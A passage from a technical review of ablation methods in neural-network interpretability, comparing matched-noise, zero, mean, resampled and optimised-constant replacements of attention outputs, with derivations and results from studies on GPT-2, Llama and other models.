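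The way the method chooses its mixture also weakens the guarantee. The search uses the correct class to adjust $\lambda$ separately for each image. In ResNet-50 this raised accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4% at one setting, because the search could suppress evidence for wrong classes. When a second network predicted $\lambda$ without access to the label, accuracy at the same setting was 66.0%. The zero-scored regions are therefore dispensable partly because fitting the mask to the correct class helps the network classify the image from the remaining regions.

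Replacing a whole attention output with noise involves no such search. If the model still predicts the right token, the output was not necessary for that prediction, given everything else in the model. That condition matters when an experimenter tests heads one at a time, because two interchangeable heads will each seem unnecessary. A heatmap from one noisy run avoids this problem because noise covers all the zero-scored regions at once.

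Nothing comparable follows from a score above zero. The bound may have overestimated the information, or another mixture might have done without the region.

In their original evaluation, Schulz and colleagues tested the heatmaps but not the bit counts. They compared their method with ten others on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, measuring what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object. Their best share was 0.620 on ResNet-50, against 0.468 for the best other method, and 0.593 against 0.441 on VGG-16. A second test deleted parts of the image in order of their scores. Their method led in every setting but one, where an older method scored 0.577 and theirs 0.573.

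### Noise bottlenecks in language models

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the matched mixture to attention heads in GPT-2 to find circuits, which are small sets of components that together perform a task. Each head gets one learned $\lambda$, shared across all prompts, and noise with the mean and variance of that head's output over the current batch. An optimiser adjusts all the $\lambda$s together to keep the noisy model's predictions close to the intact model's, while a penalty on information pushes towards more noise. The heads with the highest $\lambda$ form the circuit.

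Bian and colleagues tested the method on the Mary-and-John task and on one where the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and must supply a later year. On the names task, the method recovered the circuit known from earlier work better than the rival methods did. On the years task, it did worse than ACDC, an older method that removes connections one by one, and the gap in the circuits' performance was clearest when the circuit had to be small. The researchers suggest that the years task is harder to learn because it has many acceptable answers.

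These results are limited evidence about matched-noise ablation. The information penalty sums over all components before applying the Gaussian formula, so it doesn't give a bit count for each head. Bian and colleagues also used noise only to guide the search for a circuit. When they tested the finished circuit, they replaced the excluded heads with activations from altered prompts, so the reported scores don't measure the effect of replacing a head completely with noise.

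*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) inserts a trainable noisy layer between the frozen body and the output head of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to stop the models from reproducing copyrighted books word for word. The layer substantially reduced this copying, and the models' results on standard benchmarks were competitive. The layer adds noise only during training. At inference it passes on the mean of each learned distribution, so there is no Gaussian channel whose information could be bounded, and the reduction in copying must come from what the layer learned to discard.

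Bit counts have a more direct meaning in Murphy's vision transformer, which was trained with noisy channels from the start. When about one nat passed through the attention heads for every ten image patches, the model was one to two percentage points more accurate than a model without attention. Ten times as much information added about two more points. Over much of the range, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information. The first fraction of a nat therefore improved accuracy far more than a later one, so the number of bits about the image is evidently a poor measure of how much they help.

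### The input, the answer and what later layers can read

A model's internal vectors contain far more information about its input than the model needs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last position of a standard language model. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's vectors. In exact arithmetic, the final vector at the last position of an intact model therefore holds all the information about the prompt, whether or not the model uses it.

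An attention output contains much less information about the answer than about the input. It might identify an entire paragraph and still contain little information about the next token. The amount also depends on which answer the experimenter chooses. Huang and colleagues show this for heatmaps of image–text models, where a caption serves as the answer. When the caption doesn't fit the image, the standard method still highlights some region, because its objective rewards any statistical link between the two.

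Neither quantity measures what an attention layer contributes. The layer brings information to a position that lacked it, and can put that information into a form that later layers can use. It adds no mutual information to the model's state as a whole, because its output is fully determined by its weights and the residual vectors at the current and earlier positions.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure for the second of these. Their example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run, and define

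$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach on the answer $Y$ when it sees $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss without $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing $R$ can increase usable information, as decryption does, though it can never increase mutual information.

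For an attention layer, the most relevant version of usable information includes only what the output adds to the residual stream. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this kind of conditional measure, the information in one variable that is usable beyond what another already provides. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of functions the later layers could compute with different weights, and training found the best weights, then a total ablation raises the loss by at least this conditional information. The increase can be larger because the later layers keep weights that suit the intact model.

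Researchers also measure usable information without ablating anything, and the result depends on how they read the information out. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) computes two scores for each layer of a language model. One measures how well a trained linear probe recovers the next token from the residual stream. The other measures how well the model's own output matrix does so when applied directly to the stream, with no further training. A layer can score well on the first and badly on the second, and neither score shows how the remaining layers would process the information. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it.

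Total ablation removes all three kinds of information from the attention output. Xu and colleagues prove that independent variables carry no usable information about each other, whatever the set of predictors, and information about the answer is also zero. The ablation effect therefore can't show whether the attention output supplied a fact the model had no other way to get, or one that was still in the residual stream in a form the later layers couldn't read.

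### What the noise hides in the residual stream

When noise $\epsilon$ replaces the attention output, the next component receives $x + \epsilon$, where $x$ is the stream before the addition, and the randomness partly hides $x$. A constant $c$ doesn't have this effect, because everything in $x$ can still be recovered from $x + c$. If a coordinate of the stream is Gaussian with variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, the sum carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 4) = 1.16$ bits about that coordinate of $x$. The real attention output also varies from text to text, but it is a fixed function of the text, so it adds no randomness.

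A token's identity, spread across hundreds of coordinates, easily survives noise of this size, but a faint signal may not. A signal that contributes a variance of 0.01 to a single coordinate keeps about 0.007 bits there, even if nothing else in the stream interferes. Noise over a whole layer's output can cause this loss in nearly every direction of the stream, whereas noise drawn before $W_O$ for a single head affects only the directions that head can write to.

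Matched noise can remove information that earlier layers supplied and that mean ablation would have preserved. The rise in loss under noise includes the effect of removing this information, even though the ablated layer did not supply it.

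## How noise differs from zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacements

Zeros, averages, matched noise, resampled outputs and trained constants all remove the current text's information from an attention output, yet they can give very different ablation effects for the same layer. Part of the reason is geometric, since some replacements land further from the original output than others. The rest depends on how later layers respond to what they receive. ("Matched noise" in this comparison takes its moments from a dataset, so it is independent of the current text.)

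### Distance from the original output

Let $a$ be the real output, which varies from text to text with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $r$ be an independent replacement with mean $m$ and covariance $S$. The difference $a - r$ has mean $\mu - m$, and because of the independence its covariance is $\Sigma + S$. The expected squared distance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - r\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \operatorname{tr}S + \lVert\mu - m\rVert^2,$$

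where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. A constant has $S = 0$. Matched noise and resampled outputs both have $S = \Sigma$ and $m = \mu$. The last column of the table uses a two-coordinate output with mean $(3, 0)$, unit variances and no correlation.

| Replacement | Expected squared distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | 11 |
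| Mean | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 2 |
| Matched noise | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 4 |
| Resampled output | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 4 |
| Optimal constant $a^*$ | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu - a^*\rVert^2$ | at least 2 |

Zeros are furthest from the original output in this example only because the mean is large. Noise is further away than zeros whenever $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ exceeds $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. This is probably common for attention outputs, since most of the coordinates Pochinkov and colleagues plotted were symmetric around zero. For such outputs, zeros and the mean are nearly the same replacement, and noise is about twice as far away as either in squared distance.

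The optimal constant is no closer to the layer's real output than the mean is, yet by definition no constant does less damage, so distance is a poor guide to damage. Distance also can't distinguish noise that matches the full covariance from noise that matches only the variances, because the two covariance matrices have the same trace.

### A linear readout

Suppose that later layers respond to the output only through one weighted sum of its coordinates, $w^\top a$, and that the damage is the squared error in this sum. The same reasoning as before gives

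$$\mathbb{E}\,(w^\top a - w^\top r)^2 = w^\top\Sigma w + w^\top S w + \big(w^\top(\mu - m)\big)^2.$$

Mean ablation leaves an error of $w^\top\Sigma w$. Full-covariance noise and resampling leave exactly twice that for every component, so all three methods rank components in the same order. A noise effect should therefore be larger than a published mean-ablation effect even if nothing else differs.

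Replacing the output with zeros can change the order because it adds $(w^\top\mu)^2$ to the error. If $w = (1, 0)$ in the example above, the errors are 1 for the mean, 2 for noise and 10 for zeros. Nine of the ten units of error for zeros come from removing a constant that was the same for every text.

Noise that matches only the variances leaves an error of $w^\top\Sigma w + w^\top\operatorname{diag}(\Sigma)\,w$, where $\operatorname{diag}(\Sigma)$ is $\Sigma$ with all the covariances set to zero. Take two coordinates with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9:

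| Readout $w$ | Mean | Full-covariance noise | Per-coordinate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

With $w = (1, -1)$, later layers use the difference between two coordinates that nearly always move together. This difference hardly varies in real outputs, but independent per-coordinate noise makes it vary a lot, so the error is eleven times that of mean replacement. With $w = (1, 1)$, later layers use the sum, which varies less under per-coordinate noise than in real outputs, so per-coordinate noise gives a smaller error than full-covariance noise.

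Per-coordinate noise can reverse the ranking of two components. A second component with the same readout as the one in the first row, but with variances of 0.5 and no correlation, has an error of 1.0 under mean replacement and 2.0 under either kind of noise. Mean replacement and full-covariance noise both make it five times as important as the first component, while per-coordinate noise ranks the first component higher, with an error of 2.2 against 2.0. The problem should be most severe when the experimenter draws noise for a single head after the output matrix, because the head fills only a fraction of the dimensions there and its coordinates must therefore be strongly related.

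### Curvature

Real models aren't linear in their attention outputs. Let $\ell(a)$ be the loss on one text when the experimenter writes $a$ in place of the output, and write the noise as $\mu + \varepsilon$. A second-order expansion around the mean gives

$$\ell(\mu + \varepsilon) \approx \ell(\mu) + g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\mu$ and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives there. The linear term averages to zero because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The average of $\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$ is $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$, so

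$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mu + \varepsilon) - \ell(\mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

Noise does this much more damage than the mean. For the linear readout, $H = 2ww^\top$, so the formula gives the extra $w^\top\Sigma w$ found above.

The formula is a standard result about training with noise. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives it for noise of equal variance on a network's input. *PRISM* (2026) derives it for noise on token embeddings, with a remainder that is third-order in the size of the noise if the loss is smooth enough. For Gaussian noise the third-order term also vanishes because all odd moments are zero, as *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) points out for noise inside a network.

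A resampled output has the same mean and covariance as matched noise, so both give the same second-order term. The two methods can differ only through third and higher moments.

Noise can also do less damage than the mean. If the loss is convex in the attention output, Jensen's inequality guarantees, with no approximation, that noise does at least as much damage as the mean. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is convex in the final token scores, so the guarantee would hold for an attention output that reached those scores without passing through an MLP or a normalisation step. Elsewhere in the model, the curvature of the loss can have either sign. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) studies this same difference between a function's average value and its value at the average input. It gives the sine function as an example,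 where the difference is exactly zero for any distribution symmetric around zero, however large its variance.

How good is the approximation? It is reliable for small noise, and matched noise is as large as the real variation of the layer. A toy model shows what can happen. A head writes $+1$ when the right answer is "yes" and $-1$ when it is "no", each for half of all texts, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4a})$. The average losses, in nats, are:

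| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Zeros, the mean or the optimal constant (all equal to 0 here) | 0.69 |
| Matched noise | 1.75 |
| Resampled output | 2.02 |

The curvature at zero is 4, so the formula predicts a loss of $0.69 + 2 = 2.69$ for both noise and resampling. The true values are lower because the loss straightens out away from the mean. The formula can also underestimate the effect of noise near a sharp bend, such as the one in ReLU, a common activation function in MLPs that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no curvature at an input of −1, so the formula predicts no effect from noise of unit variance, but the average output rises from 0 to 0.083. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) assumes for its expansion that the function has three derivatives and that the third is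 bounded. It handles ReLU separately, as a function that meets this condition only piecewise.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how GPT-2 small's predictions change as the residual stream moves further in a chosen direction. The typical curve started flat and then rose roughly linearly. Curvature measured on the flat part would badly underestimate the effect of a large move. The flat part may also be specific to activations the model itself produces, because *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial ones. An average output is artificial in the same sense, so the curvature there may differ from the curvature around real outputs.

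Lee and Heimersheim also have evidence on whether the second moments capture most of the effect. Moving an activation along the difference between two Gaussian vectors with the covariance of real activations changed the predictions more than moving it in a direction drawn without regard to covariance, and about as much as moving it along the difference between two real activations. This fits the second-order argument. But a replacement also subtracts the original vector, and when they moved the original activation towards a new one, a real target had more effect than a Gaussian one. These experiments disturbed the whole stream rather than one attention output, but they suggest that resampling may do somewhat more damage than matched noise, as it does in the toy model.

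### Layer normalisation

The model normalises the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP. LayerNorm, the original version, subtracts the average of the coordinates at a position and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, only divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply every coordinate by a learned gain. Qin and colleagues note in an appendix that, apart from the fixed gain, RMSNorm only multiplies the vector by a positive factor. The next component therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length.

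This affects constants and noise differently. Suppose the stream has length 10 before the addition, and the attention output has mean zero, has length 6.6 and is perpendicular to the stream. The intact sum then has length 12, since $100 + 44 = 144$.

Mean ablation adds nothing in this case, so the sum has length 10. After normalisation, the earlier layers' contributions are 20% larger than in the intact run. As a result, a later attention head may focus more sharply, and an MLP neuron may cross a threshold.

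Matched noise, if its variance is spread over many dimensions, is nearly perpendicular to both the stream and the real output. The sum again has a length of about 12, so the earlier layers' contributions keep their usual scale. But the sum also contains a random vector of length 6.6, which normalisation can't remove. The noisy sum points about 46 degrees away from the intact one, compared with 34 degrees for mean ablation. If every sum is normalised to length 1, the squared distance from the intact sum is 0.61 for noise and 0.33 for mean ablation. Noise therefore moves the sum 1.8 times as far in squared distance, slightly less than the factor of two without normalisation.

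The scale is only roughly right, because a real output that tends to cancel or reinforce the stream leaves it with a different length. If later layers ignore some direction, a trained constant of suitable length in that direction could in principle restore the scale without adding a misleading signal.

Changes of scale may not matter much when the ablated component is small. Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined after disturbing one or two neurons. That figure doesn't apply to a whole attention layer, which contributes far more to the norm of the residual stream.

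Zeros are also a problem when the layer's mean output is large. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing even an irrelevant component removes its constant contribution to the residual stream, which can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, zero ablation was so disruptive that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

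### Deletion and spoofing

In the toy model, zeros and noise both remove all information about the answer, but the loss is 0.69 with zeros and 1.75 with noise. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing describes this difference. Deletion removes information about the text that later layers would have used, while spoofing inserts false information. A spoofing replacement may make the model process the text as if it were a different text, or it may conflict with what other components supply and produce a state that never occurred in training.

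Their illustration is more extreme than the toy model. A classifier with two possible inputs relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and always gives its answer a probability of 1. Without that component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

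The toy numbers divide up in the same way. The rise from 0.02 to 0.69 is due to deletion, which leaves the model with an even guess. The remaining 1.06 for noise and 1.3 for resampling are due to spoofing. Half of all noise draws have the wrong sign, and on those draws the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

Ahmad and colleagues place such replacements on a common scale they call the dose. For one coordinate that separates two classes of text, $+1$ is the value it has in the intact run, $-1$ is the value for the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. If the classes are equally common and nothing else affects the coordinate, the mean has a dose of 0 and a resampled value has a dose of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The dose of matched noise then follows a standard normal distribution, so about a third of the draws lie outside the natural range. The dose of a zero replacement depends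 on the data. For a coordinate that is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, zero has a dose of $-4$ on the true statements, which reverses the signal, and $+4$ on the false ones, which exaggerates it.

### The optimal constant as a lower bound

Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They ask how well the model could have performed without the component, and answer with the constant that gives the lowest average loss:

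$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is the model's prediction on text $X$ with component $\mathcal{A}$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this prediction is from the intact model's.

They prove that no total ablation does less damage. Let $r$ be any random replacement that is independent of the text. Hold $r$ at a particular value $a$ for a moment. Independence means that knowing this value says nothing about which text came up, so the average loss over texts is $g(a)$, just as if $a$ were a constant. Averaging over all values of $r$ gives

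$$\mathbb{E}_{X,r}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, r),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big) = \mathbb{E}_r\,g(r) \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*),$$

because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value being averaged.

Li and Janson did not test matched noise, but their proof does not depend on the distribution of $r$. The ablation effect with noise is therefore at least as large as the effect with the optimal constant, provided that both use the same texts and the same loss. Noise from the single-vector recipe falls outside the theorem because its size depends on the current output, so in principle it could have a smaller effect than any constant. If the experimenter draws new noise at every token, the guarantee requires a separate constant for each position. A single constant shared by all positions could have a larger effect than the noise.

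Gradient descent finds the constant but may not reach the true minimum. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the constant at the mean and trains it for up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20 examples, stopping early if the loss on held-out data hasn't improved for 150 steps. If matched noise appears to do less damage than such a constant, the likely explanations are incomplete training, too few noise draws or noise that still carries information about the text.

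Under Li and Janson's definitions, any effect of a total ablation beyond $g(a^*)$ is spoofing. This label is slightly too broad for noise, because the excess also includes damage from random variation drowning out faint signals that other components wrote to the stream. That damage is closer to deleting those components' information than to inserting false information.

### How large the excess was

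The researchers ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn on the Mary-and-John task, and measured how far the predictions diverged from the intact model's. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resample ablation. Most of the effect measured by the common methods was therefore spoofing, as defined above.

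The averages over all components differ even more:

| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled output | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The counterfactual method replaces the head's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson treat this as the best earlier method where it is available, because the replacements fit the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation gives the ranking closest to the counterfactual one. Zeros give a clearly different ranking, as expected if constant offsets inflate some of their effects.

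These figures allow a rough check of the linear theory. For small changes the divergence is approximately quadratic, so resampling should do twice as much damage as the mean. Dividing 33.0 by 17.7 gives a ratio of about 1.9 for a typical component, though this is approximate because a ratio of medians isn't the median of the ratios. The ratio of the averages is 1.4. Matched noise should give a similar ratio if the shape of its distribution doesn't matter much. The linear theory also predicts that the mean is the best constant, which Li and Janson show is true when the model is linear in the output and the loss is squared distance. But in GPT-2 the best constant did a third of the mean's damage, so the model's response to these outputs was far from linear.

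The gaps were also large when the researchers replaced many components at once. In GPT-2 small, the best circuits with 1,000 of the 32,491 connections had a loss 62% lower with trained constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled outputs. Resampling therefore gave about three times the loss of mean replacement, while the linear theory predicts twice the loss. Trained constants also gave a 32% lower loss than counterfactual outputs. Li and Janson stress this result in their conference slides because a counterfactual output removes less information than a constant, and so would do less damage if deleting information were the main cause of the loss.

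One experiment compared a trained constant with unmatched Gaussian noise. In causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores part of the intact computation and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. The usual corruption adds noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the probability when the subject was corrupted with noise and 42.6% when it was corrupted with a trained constant. In a stretch of layers that seemed unimportant, the figures were 7.0% and 1.7%, so noise showed a smaller contrast between important and unimportant layers.

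Li and Janson also replaced whole attention outputs with trained constants, at the last token of a text and in every layer after a given one. When the replacement began after about the 35th of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the predictions changed by less than 0.01. The last position evidently needed little further information from other positions by then.

In optimal ablation, even the best constant may mislead later layers if a component always writes a strong, specific signal, because there may be no neutral value to replace it with. Training may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the intact model wasn't using. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity. Their argument is plausible but not demonstrated, and the backup behaviour that other researchers have found in language models counts against it. Optimal ablation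 also requires training a constant for each task and component, whereas noise requires only a mean and a covariance.

### Arguments for resampling and for noise

The case for resampling comes mainly from *Causal scrubbing*, a paper on a method for testing explanations of what a network computes. *Causal scrubbing* argues in an appendix that zeros and averages remove variation the model may depend on. Its example is a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, and a third module, M3, takes over when M2 is off. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation has the same effect as switching M2 off, so M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and M2 seems irrelevant. A resampled output doesn't activate M3, so performance falls.

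Matched noise would give the same result as resampling here, because it varies as much as M2's real output. Noise and resampling correctly indicate that the model uses M2, and the mean correctly indicates that it can do without M2, so the right replacement depends on which of these we want to test. Li and Janson ask only whether a model can do without a component. They accept that zeros accurately measure the effect of deletion in a model trained with dropout, but add that dropout spreads the same work over many components, which makes the model harder to analyse.

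*Causal scrubbing* also warns that a mean output may fall where no real outputs do, so that the model's behaviour there is an accidental result of training. For example, if a module is irrelevant to some set of texts but the model produces larger numbers when the module is set to its mean, mean ablation will seem to worsen the model's predictions if they were already too high and to improve them if they were too low. Noise doesn't depend on a single point, although many of its draws may also fall where real outputs don't. Resampling inserts only vectors that the component has actually produced.

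Li and Janson reply that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A network's internal values almost determine one another, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never encountered, even if each part is familiar. A familiar combination can still mislead, as when the model confidently answers a question from a different input.

The main argument for noise is that it doesn't import content from another text. But full-covariance noise varies exactly as much as real outputs along any direction that later layers use, so it can still insert a false signal. Rare features best show how this differs from resampling. Suppose that a head writes 10 in some direction for 1% of texts and 0 for the rest. Resampling inserts a 0 in 99% of runs and a false 10 in the others. Matched noise has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so it inserts a small false value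 nearly every time, and often a negative one that the head never writes. If later layers respond only to values above 5, the noise practically never triggers them, while resampling sometimes does. If they respond in proportion to the value, the noise disturbs every run. Noise and resampling have the same expected squared error.

Neither method generally does less damage than the other. Pochinkov and colleagues, who did not include noise in their comparison, found that the least damaging replacement varied with the model and the setting, and that resampling usually did the most damage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists Gaussian noise among the replacements that can push a model far from its normal operation, but this refers to unmatched noise on the token embeddings.

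An experimenter who has estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the noise can also run mean ablation, which needs only $\mu$. Running both on the same texts takes little extra work, and the difference between their effects is the damage from the random variation alone.

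## What experiments comparing replacement methods found

The comparisons in this section set zeros against averages, or one of these against real outputs from other inputs. None of them includes matched noise, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They do show how much a result can depend on the replacement, and the formulas for a linear readout indicate roughly where noise would fall. (A comparison between several kinds of noise comes with the application to vision-language models.)

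### Where zeros and averages agreed

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that a model needs for a particular skill. For mathematics they used 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and ran Llama-3.1-8B on them 100 times. Each time they zeroed a different 2% of the model's 1,024 heads. A regression on the 100 scores then estimated how much each head mattered. They took the five heads with the largest estimated losses and ablated them together on the full benchmarks, once with zeros and once with the heads' mean outputs:

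| Benchmark | Change with zeros (points) | Change with means (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General language tasks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over four random samples of questions. Mean replacement lowered scores slightly less on both mathematics tests, but the gaps of four or five points are within that variation. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6 points, so either replacement clearly distinguishes the mathematics heads from random ones.

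Zeroing two of the five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 35%. Earlier researchers had found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Because the output of heads like these differs for each problem, their average output contains almost no information about the numbers in any particular problem and is about as useless to later layers as a vector of zeros.

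The researchers chose the heads by zeroing, so their search would have missed any heads that matter under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. The comparison could still show whether zeroing exaggerates the importance of the chosen heads, and there was little sign of that.

A high correlation between two replacement methods is less informative when both write nearly the same value. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. They overwrote individual coordinates of the residual stream rather than attention outputs. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and used half of them to find the 1% of coordinates whose magnitude differed most between the two versions. They then overwrote those coordinates and measured,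 on the other half, how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points when the replacement was zeros and 7.88 points when it was a mean. The drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute the low figure for GPT-2 to its mean activations, which are often far from zero. In the five models with high correlations, the means had magnitudes of about 0.0001 or less, so the two methods were practically the same intervention and almost guaranteed to agree. The researchers do not explain the figure for Gemma.

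The study also used an unusual mean, a single number averaged over all coordinates in all layers. Ordinary mean ablation replaces each coordinate with its own average. If a coordinate always stays near 5 in a model whose overall mean is 0.0001, replacing it with either zero or the overall mean moves it to about 0, while ordinary mean ablation would leave it near 5. The high correlations therefore don't show that zero ablation and ordinary mean ablation give similar results.

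Replacing randomly chosen coordinates with the pooled mean caused a loss of 5.82 points, compared with 1.68 for zeros. As a result, the gap between targeted and random coordinates shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1. If random coordinates in the five models with tiny means lost about the same under both methods, the extra loss must come from GPT-2 and Gemma and average more than 14 points across the two.

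Matched noise from the single-vector recipe could have a worse version of this problem, because it also pools across coordinates. Suppose one coordinate in a thousand has the value 1,000 and the others are 0. The pooled mean is 1, which is a small error for the ordinary coordinates, but the pooled standard deviation is about 32, so the recipe would give them all noise of that size. Whether attention outputs contain such outliers depends on the model, and looking at the largest coordinates is enough to check. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each coordinate avoids the problem.

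The broadest of these checks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and science questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters. The researchers used two automatic methods to score components on each example, kept the top 10%, and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit to measure two of its properties.

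One property was necessity, which compares the circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is $(70-20)/90 = 0.56$. The other property, specificity, was how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when the circuits of other tasks are removed.

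The main experiments used zeros, and the researchers repeated them with means taken separately at each token position. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 with either scoring method. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. The averages were close too:

| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros (points) | Specificity gap, means (points) |
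|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, first scoring method | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, second method | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, first method | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, second method | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The study's main conclusion holds with both zeros and means as replacements. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. The average specificity gap is somewhat larger with means than with zeros in every row. This may be because zeros also remove constant contributions that all tasks need, which would cause the same damage whichever task's circuit is removed.

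This is good evidence about circuits but weaker evidence about attention outputs. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that the first scoring method found in the two Gemma models. The experiments also removed many components at once, often tens. Accuracy can then fall so far that the choice of replacement hardly matters, which raises the correlation. Even when two methods agree on a whole circuit, they can disagree about a single head in it.

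### Where the replacement changed the result

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* had already reported a less reassuring result for the best-known circuit, which performs the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. The researchers kept the circuit, replaced everything outside it, and measured how much of the gap between the right and wrong names' scores remained. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%, using means as the replacements.

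The score was consistently lower with resampled outputs than with means. The difference was highly significant when the researchers replaced whole outputs ($p = 0.00001$), but not when they replaced individual connections between components. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% in the version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

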